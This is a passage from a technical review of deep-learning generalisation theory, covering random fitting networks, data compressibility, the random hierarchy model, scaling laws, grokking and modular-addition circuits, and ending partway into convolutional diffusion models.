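| Data and network | Full batch: 30 images | 300 | 600 | Small batches: 30 images | 300 | 600 |
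|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, basic | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, basic | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

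Every gap was much smaller with 600 images than with 30. Between 300 and 600 images, four of the twelve gaps widened, mostly by about a point. Repeated training runs often differed by several points, so these increases may be due to chance.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, because the solutions that fit the training data then vary widely in quality. As the data increase, these solutions become more alike, and a typical one comes closer to the one gradient descent finds.

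However, the trend looks different when measured as a ratio of test errors. For the basic network on MNIST with 30 training images, a typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch training did. With 600 images, it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Accuracy gaps tend to shrink as both methods improve, so a narrowing gap doesn't always mean that gradient descent is losing its advantage.

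The amount of data is also unlikely to be the only reason the earlier studies disagreed. Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiment used 250 images, fewer than the 300 with which Pakman and colleagues still found gaps of 6 to 17 points. But its network had only 362 weights, or about 1.4 per image, while Pakman and colleagues' basic network had about 250 per image. The ratio of images to weights may matter more than the number of images.

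### Why a random fitting network can generalise

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) proves that guess and check generalises if a small "teacher" network produced the labels. The theorem covers two-class problems in which each weight has a limited number of possible values.

Let p be the probability that one random guess computes the same function as the teacher. Guess and check then takes at most about 1/p guesses on average, because the teacher's function fits any training set. The guesses don't depend on the data, so the program is in effect choosing from a fixed list of about 1/p functions. A function with an error rate above ε fits n training examples by luck with probability at most e^(−εn). It is therefore unlikely that even one such function on the list fits all the examples once n is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

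The size of the large network affects this result only through p. Suppose the teacher has 100 inputs and 3 hidden neurons, the large network has 1,000 hidden neurons, there are no biases, and every weight has 16 possible values, including zero. The large network copies the teacher if three of its neurons have the right weights and the other 997 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 300 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing ones, while the other 99,700 weights can have any value, so p is at least 16^(−1,300).

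With these numbers, about 72,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 5% with 95% confidence. A bound based on all 101,000 weights would require about 5.6 million examples. The theorem also shows that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, the share with a high error falls exponentially as the training set grows.

The proof does not carry over directly to continuous weights, because a random number between −1 and 1 has no chance of being exactly zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this problem for ReLU networks of any depth. It assumes that a small network with w neurons in each of d layers reproduces the correct outputs to within a small tolerance. The large network has W neurons in each of D layers, and its weights are spread evenly over a fixed range.

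A deep lift is a copy of the small network inside the large one. In each layer, w neurons reproduce the small network, and their weights have to be close to the right values. The spare neurons receive almost no input from these neurons and have strongly negative biases, so ReLU sets their activations to zero. The weights leading out of the spare neurons therefore don't affect the output and can take any value in the range.

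In a network with W = 100, D = 10 and w = 5, each layer has 100 × 100 weights. Only the 5 × 100 weights leading out of the working neurons are constrained, which makes about wWD = 5,000 out of 100,000 for the whole network, ignoring the biases and the first and last layers. Madhow and Wang then compare two volumes:

1. If each constrained weight has to lie in an interval q times narrower than the full range, the copies fill at least a share of q^(−wWD) of all settings. All of them fit the training data.
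2. A setting that is wrong on more than a share t of all inputs fits n random training examples with a probability of at most e^(−tn). On average, such bad settings fill at most a share of e^(−tn).
3. Dividing the second share by the first gives e^(wWD ln q − tn). Once t is larger than wWD ln q / n, bad settings take up a negligible part of the space of fitting solutions.

With q = 1,000 and a million training examples, the threshold for t is about 3.5%. If all 100,000 weights had to be close to the right values, the threshold would be 69%.

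The small network's depth enters through q. Each layer can amplify a small change in the weights, so a deeper network may need exponentially narrower intervals, which makes ln q proportional to d. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is therefore at most about

wdWD / n

Some deep networks are less sensitive to small changes and have a better rate. The bound also holds for any small network that explains the data, so the smallest such network determines the guarantee, even if nobody knows which network that is.

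Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. They add narrow spikes to the small network, each of which changes the output at one mislabelled example and almost nowhere else. With m wrong labels, the bound becomes about W(wD + m)d/n, so a randomly chosen network that fits the data can generalise even though it also fits the wrong labels. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly that share multiplied by W, so with 1% of the labels wrong it is useless for a network more than about 100 neurons wide.

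Even with perfect labels, the bound grows with W and D. It shows that extra neurons and layers do less harm than the number of weights suggests, but it does not explain why larger networks often generalise better, as larger ResNets did in Li and Xu's experiments.

### How much volume explains

Pakman and colleagues object that the volume hypothesis is not a basic explanation. Whether a setting generalises depends on the new examples as well as on the architecture and the training set. With random labels, for example, no setting that fits the training set is likely to do better than chance on new images. The claim that good solutions fill most of the space may therefore only restate that a randomly chosen network that fits the training set does well.

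Simplicity bias avoids this problem, because researchers can measure how often random weights produce each function before anyone chooses a task. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat large volume as a consequence of simplicity bias. On this view, good solutions fill most of the space when the correct function is simple enough for random weights to produce it fairly often. The proofs make this precise, because they depend entirely on how likely random weights are to reproduce a small network.

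The volume hypothesis is still useful as a claim about training. Scherlis and Belrose describe a strong version, in which the probability that training finds a particular fitting solution is exactly proportional to that solution's volume. They think this is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent settles much faster in steep directions than in flat ones and so does not spread evenly over a region. They prefer a weaker version, in which the probability that training ends anywhere in a whole region is proportional to that region's volume. They suggest this could also explain why Adam often generalises worse than SGD, since Adam may partly cancel out the uneven mapping from weights to functions.

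No experiment has tested the weaker version on a large network. Scherlis and Belrose compared the volumes of finished networks, which does not show how often training reaches each region. The counting experiments used at most 2,500 images, and Pakman and colleagues also restricted the weights in theirs to two values. In direct comparisons with reasonably chosen starting weights, gradient descent usually did better than random selection, though the results of Yang and colleagues are an exception.

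The theorems also assume that a small network can fit the data, and for photographs nobody has shown how small it could be. If a network with 100,000 weights of 8 bits each could label ImageNet perfectly, the formula ln(1/p)/n would give an error bound of about 43%, even without counting the weights needed to silence spare neurons. A much better guarantee would require a far simpler rule for getting the correct labels from the images, and whether one exists depends on the data.

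## Structure in the data

A preference for simple functions improves predictions only where simple functions give the right answers. The deep-lift theorem of Madhow and Wang, for example, gives a useful guarantee only if a small network can label the images correctly. Explaining generalisation therefore requires a claim about the world as well as about networks, namely that the images and programs people care about have short descriptions that a network can express and training can find.

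### Labels that compress

The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible labellings of the data, and almost none of these can be described much more briefly than by listing every label. Any compression program can shorten at most about one list in a million by 21 bits or more. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real datasets are among the rare ones that can be compressed, and that networks succeed because they favour compressible answers.

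Their evidence is that a trained classifier can compress the labels it predicts. Someone who has the images can recover every label from the network and a list of corrections, which is short if the network usually gives the right label a high probability. With n images, the total length in bits is about

n × loss / ln 2 + size of the compressed network

Listing the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 takes 166,000 bits. If a network compresses to 50,000 bits and has an average loss of 0.35, correcting its predictions takes another 25,000 bits, for a total of 75,000. The chance that random labels would have such a short description is less than 1 in 2^90,000. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the real labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 far enough to rule out random labelling.

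They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, into images and trained convolutional networks on them. Neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, yet description-length bounds accounted for most of the networks' accuracy. Language models with random weights also gave higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones. Part of the preference for simplicity therefore suits many kinds of data.

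Short descriptions of how to translate programs clearly exist, because engineers have written rule-based translators by hand, but this doesn't establish that a network can express such rules compactly. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it combines a moderate number of smaller functions, each depending on only a few variables. They prove that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently has this form, since computers build their results from small logic gates. To approximate such a function of d variables to within ε, a network with one hidden layer may need about ε^(−d) weights, while a deep network whose layers follow the function's structure needs about d/ε². For eight variables and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the network with one hidden layer may need 100 million weights and the deep network 800.

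Danhofer and colleagues stress that this result concerns what networks can express. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn certain easily computed functions from examples of their inputs and outputs. Learning becomes feasible when the training data includes examples of each of the smaller functions, which may be one reason text with worked steps is so useful to language models. Otherwise, the data must contain clues to the smaller functions.

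### Locality, spectra and dimension

Photographs have regularities that might help a network generalise. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) names two that convolutional networks build in. Locality means that useful patterns lie within small patches, and translation invariance means that a pattern keeps its identity when it moves. Danhofer and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to locality, because small patches force the network to combine functions that each depend on only a few variables.

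If the right answer were a sum of scores for separate patches, the number of training examples needed would depend on the size of a patch, not the size of the picture. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, note that even lazy convolutional networks, whose features stay fixed, can learn tasks of this kind. The patch-based network of Brendel and Bethge suggests that such sums can classify ImageNet pictures fairly accurately, but they leave out any relation between distant parts of a picture.

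Natural images also have less power in fine detail than in coarse detail. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients of light to fine ripples, and in natural images the power of these waves falls with frequency, roughly following a power law. If it falls with the square of the frequency, a pattern four times as fine has one sixteenth of the power. Many sounds have similar spectra. Text follows Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Simon and colleagues think these shared statistics partly explain why one training method works on so many datasets.

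These power laws suit gradient descent, which tends to learn strong patterns first, because a few coarse patterns account for much of the variation. But the spectrum contains little information about content. Randomly shifting the waves that make up a photograph makes the objects disappear without changing the spectrum.

Images also vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimated the number of ways they vary, called the intrinsic dimension, for several datasets, and checked the method on artificial images from generators with a known number of random inputs. The number of examples that classifiers needed closely followed the intrinsic dimension and depended little on the number of pixels.

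Low dimension is still not enough to explain generalisation. Cagnetta and colleagues cite an estimate of about 50 dimensions for ImageNet. In 50 dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbouring examples takes 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, times as many examples. A method that relied on finding a close neighbour would never have enough data. Methods with fixed features can also benefit from low dimension and smoothness, so these properties do not explain why deep networks do better than such methods on many benchmarks.

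### The random hierarchy model

A car contains wheels, a wheel contains curves, and each part can take several forms. Cagnetta and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure, the random hierarchy model, that is simple enough to analyse. In a version with eight classes and three levels of eight symbols each, every class can appear as any of eight different pairs of top-level symbols. Each top-level symbol can appear as any of eight pairs of middle-level symbols, and each middle-level symbol as any of eight pairs of bottom-level symbols. Pairs that stand for the same class or symbol are synonyms. Pairs are assigned at random, but no pair stands for more than one class or symbol.

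The network receives only the eight symbols at the bottom and must predict the class. Generating an input requires one choice at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom, each among eight synonyms, so each class has 8⁷ possible inputs. The eight classes together have 8⁸, or 16,777,216.

A lookup table would need an entry for each input. The rules take up only three tables of 64 pairs each, or 192 entries in total. A network that has learned the bottom table can replace the eight input symbols with four middle-level ones. The next table reduces these four to two, and the last maps those two to the class.

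In experiments, the number of examples that deep networks needed was close to

P* ≈ n_c × m^L

where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms and L the number of levels. Here this gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues counted the task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing, which is 8.75% with eight classes. The formula describes the trend for large m, so 4,096 is an approximate figure.

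The training data doesn't label which pairs are synonyms, but the network can learn this from how often each pair occurs with each class. Synonyms can replace each other anywhere, so within any class they occur equally often. Pairs that stand for different symbols usually do not, because the random rules make some symbols more common in one class than in another. In this example, the typical difference is about 35%.

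With too few examples, these differences can't be distinguished from chance variation, because a given pair appears at a given position in only one of every 64 examples, and those examples are spread over eight classes.

| Training examples | Average appearances of a pair in each class | Typical variation due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 35% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 13% |

The variation due to chance is as large as the real differences at 4,096 examples, which is also the number the formula gives. With more data, the real differences exceed the variation due to chance.

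Gradient descent uses these counts. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a small network that sees only the first pair of symbols. In the first training step, the change to a neuron's weight for a pair depends on how often that pair occurs with each class. Synonyms have nearly the same counts, so their weights change by nearly the same amount and the neuron responds to them in the same way.

The proof covers only this small network, but experiments with deep ones agree with it. Cagnetta and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on the example with eight classes, then replaced pairs in the input with their synonyms and measured how much the activations changed. With enough training data, swapping bottom-level synonyms had little effect from the second layer onwards, middle-level ones from the third, and top-level ones from the fourth. The network learned all three levels at about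 the same training set size.

Depth was essential, because networks with one hidden layer had to train on a fixed share of all possible inputs. Deep networks succeeded with or without convolutions, but in lazy training they failed in the same way as shallow ones, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy.

Cagnetta and colleagues also changed the rules so that every pair occurred equally often in every class. The new rules were just as short, and a deep network could still express them, but the networks did little better than guessing even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Short rules are therefore not enough for gradient descent to succeed. Small parts of the input also need to help predict the class on their own, as a wheel helps predict "car".

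The original task is also neither low-dimensional nor smooth. Every string of eight symbols is a possible input, and changing one symbol can change the class. Low dimensionality and smoothness may help with photographs, but a deep network can generalise without them.

For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, which gives an estimate of 1,250 to 33,750 examples. Modern networks need a number in this range, but the range is wide, and the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses. The model also doesn't allow for ambiguous parts in real photographs, or for some forms of a part being much more common than others.

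### Similar features in different networks

If the data determine which features are useful, networks trained separately should learn similar ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments that joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple trainable layer. The combined network worked well even when one of the originals had been trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places, especially when the join was in the early layers.

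Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. For each picture, they listed the pictures with the most similar activations in each of two models, then calculated the fraction that appeared on both lists. If each list has ten pictures and three are on both, the score is 0.3. The lists overlapped more between models that did well on a wide range of tasks than between models that did badly.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often captions it represented similarly belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented similarly. They suggest that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. They accept that differences between kinds of data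 may limit this convergence, since touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour.

The strength of the convergence depends on the measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways larger models can look more alike by chance. Some similarity scores rise with the number of neurons per layer, even for unrelated activations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

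To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole comparison, and found the score τ that shuffled data rarely exceeded. They then rescaled the original score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

If the original score is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is only 0.17.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA, a common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of examples at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which examples were close to each other, but not on the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly reports that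 alignment weakened and the advantage of larger models faded when the test required closer agreement on how similar two examples were.

### From word counts to a circle of months

Language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this shape to the training text. They started with word embeddings, simple models that assign each word a vector based on how often it occurs near other words. The dot product of two words' vectors approximates a score that is positive if the words occur together more often than chance and negative if less often.

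A circle arises in a made-up example where each of the four seasons has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite one. The vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter have these scores as their dot products, and they are evenly spaced around a circle. The scores depend only on how far apart two seasons are, and Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry always leads to vectors made of sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves are usually the strongest, so the months form a circle with smaller ripples.

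The same mathematics predicts that years will lie along an open curve and that American states will form a rough map. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

They then removed all the counts of months occurring together. The circle remained, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also occur more often with some months than with others. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not.

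Two models trained on English text can therefore both represent the months as a circle because they learn from the same statistics of English. The proof covers only word embeddings, whereas large models also use context, for example to determine whether "May" is a month. Their circle becomes clearer in later layers when the text resolves this ambiguity. The theory does not explain why vision and language models place the same things near each other, although seasons affect photographs as well as sentences. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also argues that models alone are unlikely to explain the similarity, because activations depend on the data as well.

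### Scaling laws and the statistics of text

Scaling laws may be another effect of structure in the data. When data are the limiting factor, the loss on new text falls towards a minimum approximately as

loss − minimum ∝ P^(−α)

where P is the number of training tokens. Engineers measure α on small training runs and use it to predict the loss of larger ones. The law does not predict which new abilities will come with the lower loss.

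Researchers have proposed several explanations for the exponent α, including the dimension of the data and a Zipf-like distribution of the facts and skills a model has to learn. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power-law scaling on artificial data that has no power law, such as random walks on graphs, so a power law in the data may not be necessary. To choose between these theories, researchers need predictions of the exponent's value.

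Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived such a prediction from two measurements of text:

1. The link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β).
2. Chance variation in the counts shrinks as 1/√P. A link is detectable only if it is stronger than this, so the model can use context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
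3. Longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−γ).
4. Putting the usable distance into step 3 gives α = γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so α should be about 0.185. Doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times as much data and cuts the excess loss by 20%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, which gives an α of 0.141. At these rates, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data for the stories and about 140 times as much for the articles. Transformers trained from scratch on both collections followed the predicted slopes closely.

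This is an advance because α is not fitted to the loss curves it predicts. But the researchers could not measure γ by counting, since most long sequences of words occur only once. They estimated it from the losses of trained models at short context lengths. Different architectures gave similar values, which supports the view that γ is a property of the text.

The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. That held for the transformers in the experiments, but Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and methods with fixed features. The usable context there reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. In the Wikipedia articles, the links between tokens weakened at a different rate at distances beyond about 32 tokens, so an exponent measured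 at short distances may not hold at longer ones. The theory leaves out the limits set by model size and computation. For these reasons, nobody can yet derive the exponents of a leading model in advance.

### Whether the missing theory is about data

Some researchers argue that the field needs a theory of data rather than a theory of networks. The example of the months is evidence for this view, because the text alone predicts a shape that appears in several kinds of model. The random hierarchy model is further evidence, because networks that had learned the original task could not do it after its rules were changed. Simon and colleagues suggest that if trained networks mainly reflect their data, researchers who study networks may in effect be studying the data.

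But on the original version of the random hierarchy model, deep networks that learned features succeeded, while shallow and lazy ones failed on the same data. Cagnetta and colleagues also calculated that a method that explicitly groups similar pairs could find the bottom-level synonyms with about 1,450 examples (√8 × 8³) instead of 4,096. Nobody knows whether ordinary training can do the same. For some artificial hierarchies, as the amount of data grows, convolutional networks improve faster than the theory of scaling laws predicts.

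A theory of data therefore has to specify which learner it is for. Simon and colleagues ask which few statistics of a dataset determine what a network learns, and whether these differ between networks or change during training. For text, researchers have measured two candidates, β and γ. For photographs, the number of synonyms at each level might be a candidate, but the estimate for CIFAR-10 still relies on a guess.

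## Small systems in which the recipe predicts what is learned

Researchers can say what two kinds of small network learned, how the learned solution works and, at least in part, why training produced it. One kind does modular addition and similar arithmetic, and the other generates small pictures.

### Sudden generalisation in arithmetic

The sum 100 + 30 is 17 modulo 113, because 130 is 17 more than 113. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in tables of such sums and of similar operations. The networks received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 18 comes after 17.

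In the best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough. With more data, training and held-out accuracy rose closer together. On one task, when the training set was already close to the smallest workable size, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the delay by 40% to 50%. On some tables, the networks never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training entries, even when these made up 95% of the table.

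### The algorithm in the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one such network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, with strong weight decay. It fitted the training set early and generalised after about 10,000 passes through it.

The network turns numbers into angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes an angle of a × k/113 full turns, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. The calculation has three steps:

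1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of each number's angle.
2. Attention and the hidden neurons combine these with the school identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. The output weights give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is 2πk/113. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

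For 100 + 30 at frequency 14, the angle for 100 is 140.2° and the angle for 30 is 258.1°. Their cosines are −0.768 and −0.207, and their sines are 0.640 and −0.978. The first identity gives 0.159 + 0.627 = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. The angle for the correct answer, 17, is also 38.2°, so 17 scores 1. But 25, a wrong answer, has an angle of 35.0° and scores 0.998.

The network avoids such near-ties by adding up the scores from five frequencies. The table shows the total when all five are weighted equally, although the real network weights some more heavily than others.

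| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

Several measurements support this reading. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the formula, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that a network would get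 by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

This is about as complete as any description of what a trained network computes. It also let the researchers see what happened during the long delay before the network generalised, by tracking two quantities through training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the outputs, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. The excluded loss is the training loss without those frequencies, so it stays low while the network relies on memorised answers.

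For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the circuit. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was coming to rely on the circuit, although its test loss had barely moved. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers disappeared and the test loss dropped suddenly, so the drop came at the end of a gradual process. However, calculating the excluded and restricted losses requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the drop would come.

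### Why weight decay favours the circuit

Both the memorised answers and the circuit fit the training sums. Memorising takes extra weight for each additional sum, whereas the circuit uses the same weights for all of them. Weight decay therefore favours the circuit once it exists. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, networks took longer to generalise when weight decay was weaker, and never generalised without regularisation.

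*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows the same effect in a model with three weights that is meant to learn to add three numbers. Its single training example has inputs (1, 1, 1) and target 3. The weights (4, 1, −2) fit this example exactly, but for the inputs (2, 1, 0) they give 9 instead of 3. Weight decay then moves the weights along the plane of exact solutions towards the point nearest zero, (1, 1, 1), where the model adds correctly. The sum of squared weights falls from 21 to 3 while the training loss stays near zero.

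Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training has two phases for a wide range of losses when the steps are very small and weight decay is weak. Training first fits the data almost as if there were no weight decay. It then drifts towards smaller weights over a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The theorem explains the delay between fitting the data and reaching smaller weights, but whether smaller weights generalise better depends on the task.

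Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation either. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the recipe, but they produced their best-known curve without it. Nanda and colleagues mention a proposal that, in such cases, an instability in the optimiser may act as hidden regularisation. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) cites work in which penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights also led to delayed generalisation.

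The delay also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. As that size increases, training loss falls and then stays low, while test loss falls and then rises again. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights shrink to a size at which it generalises. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

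### Where the frequencies come from

A preference for small weights does not by itself explain why the circuit consists of waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the waves for a simpler network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. For the numbers a and b, a neuron computes (u_a + v_b)² and multiplies the result by a weight w_c for each answer c.

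A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all the sums, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of any wrong answer. Earlier theory shows that when the penalty on the weights is very small, the networks with the lowest total loss approach the largest margin possible for weights of a given size. Morwani and colleagues therefore looked for the network with the largest margin.

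They split each neuron's three lists of weights, u, v and w, into waves. With the waves suitably aligned, the neuron's contribution to the average margin is proportional to

Σ û_k v̂_k ŵ_k

where û_k is the strength of frequency k in u, and likewise for v and w. Suppose each list can hold one wave of strength 1, which contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each wave has a strength of 0.71, and together they contribute 2 × 0.71³, or about 0.71. A neuron therefore does best with a single frequency.

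The network as a whole does best when it uses all the frequencies. With only five, some wrong answers score closer to the right one than others do, as 25 does in the table. With all 56 at equal strength, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. Morwani and colleagues proved that, given enough neurons (448 for sums modulo 113), any network with the largest margin has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency at least once. Other networks without this pattern also fit the whole table, but their margins are smaller.

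The theorem does not cover the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, which used five frequencies instead of 56. The theorem assumes training on the complete table and measures the size of the weights by summing the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay sums the squares. In a ReLU network trained with ordinary weight decay, neurons typically had about 90% of their power at one frequency. The proof describes the best network but does not show that gradient descent reaches it.

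He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how such a network changes during training. In a network with 512 ReLU neurons that learned sums modulo 23, every neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. They showed mathematically, mostly for neurons that square their input, that the frequencies inside a neuron compete. The frequency that starts out strongest, with its input and output waves best aligned, wins because it grows exponentially faster than the rest. The random starting weights therefore determine each neuron's final frequency. When they held back part of the addition table from training, the same competition took place in a distorted form while the network memorised, and weight decay later removed what was left of the losing frequencies.

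*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that training need not find waves just because waves can solve the task, and that an earlier analysis assumed them from the outset. For networks trained with some wrong labels, it derives the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data. It also extends the method to another simple task, aiming to predict the structure of the weights before training starts.

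### Other algorithms for the same sums

Changing the recipe can change the algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They use the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues found, which has to multiply cosines and sines of the two inputs. Attention makes this easy. When they replaced attention with a fixed, equal mixture of the inputs, the network used another method, which they call the "Pizza".

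The Pizza averages the two points on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the point midway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half of their sum. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can read off the answer by finding the line. The score for answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. For 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre of the clock, which gives no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle left in place and 91.4% with three. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in each circle's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

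Zhong and colleagues then blended ordinary attention with the fixed mixture in different proportions. Networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Many networks used neither. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the figure fell to between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

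*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that one abstract algorithm describes what networks trained on modular addition do. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different solutions may depend on how detailed the description is. At a detailed level, the recipe and the task make waves likely, the strength of attention affects how a network combines them, and chance determines their frequencies. It is uncertain whether the recipe and the task make waves likely in deeper networks too.

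### How a convolutional network makes new pictures

A diffusion model that removed noise perfectly would produce only copies of its training pictures, and the reason is clear from the formula for the best possible guess. Leaving out a rescaling of the pictures, the guess that minimises the training loss is a weighted average of all the training pictures:

guess = Σ weightᵢ × pictureᵢ, with weightᵢ proportional to e^(−dᵢ²/2σ²)

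Here dᵢ is the distance between the noisy picture and training picture i, and σ is the amount of noise. Suppose there are two training pictures with squared distances of 3 and 5. When σ is 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If σ falls to 0.5 and the distances stay the same, the weights become 0.98 and 0.02. In practice, each step also moves the noisy picture towards the closer training picture, which raises that picture's weight further, until it has essentially all the weight.

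Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, asked what the best guess would be for a network that cannot carry out this calculation. A convolutional network has two limitations. It is local, because each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. It is also translation equivariant, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the same filters apply everywhere. With both limits, the best guess for a pixel is

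guess for the pixel = Σ weightⱼ × centre pixel of patchⱼ

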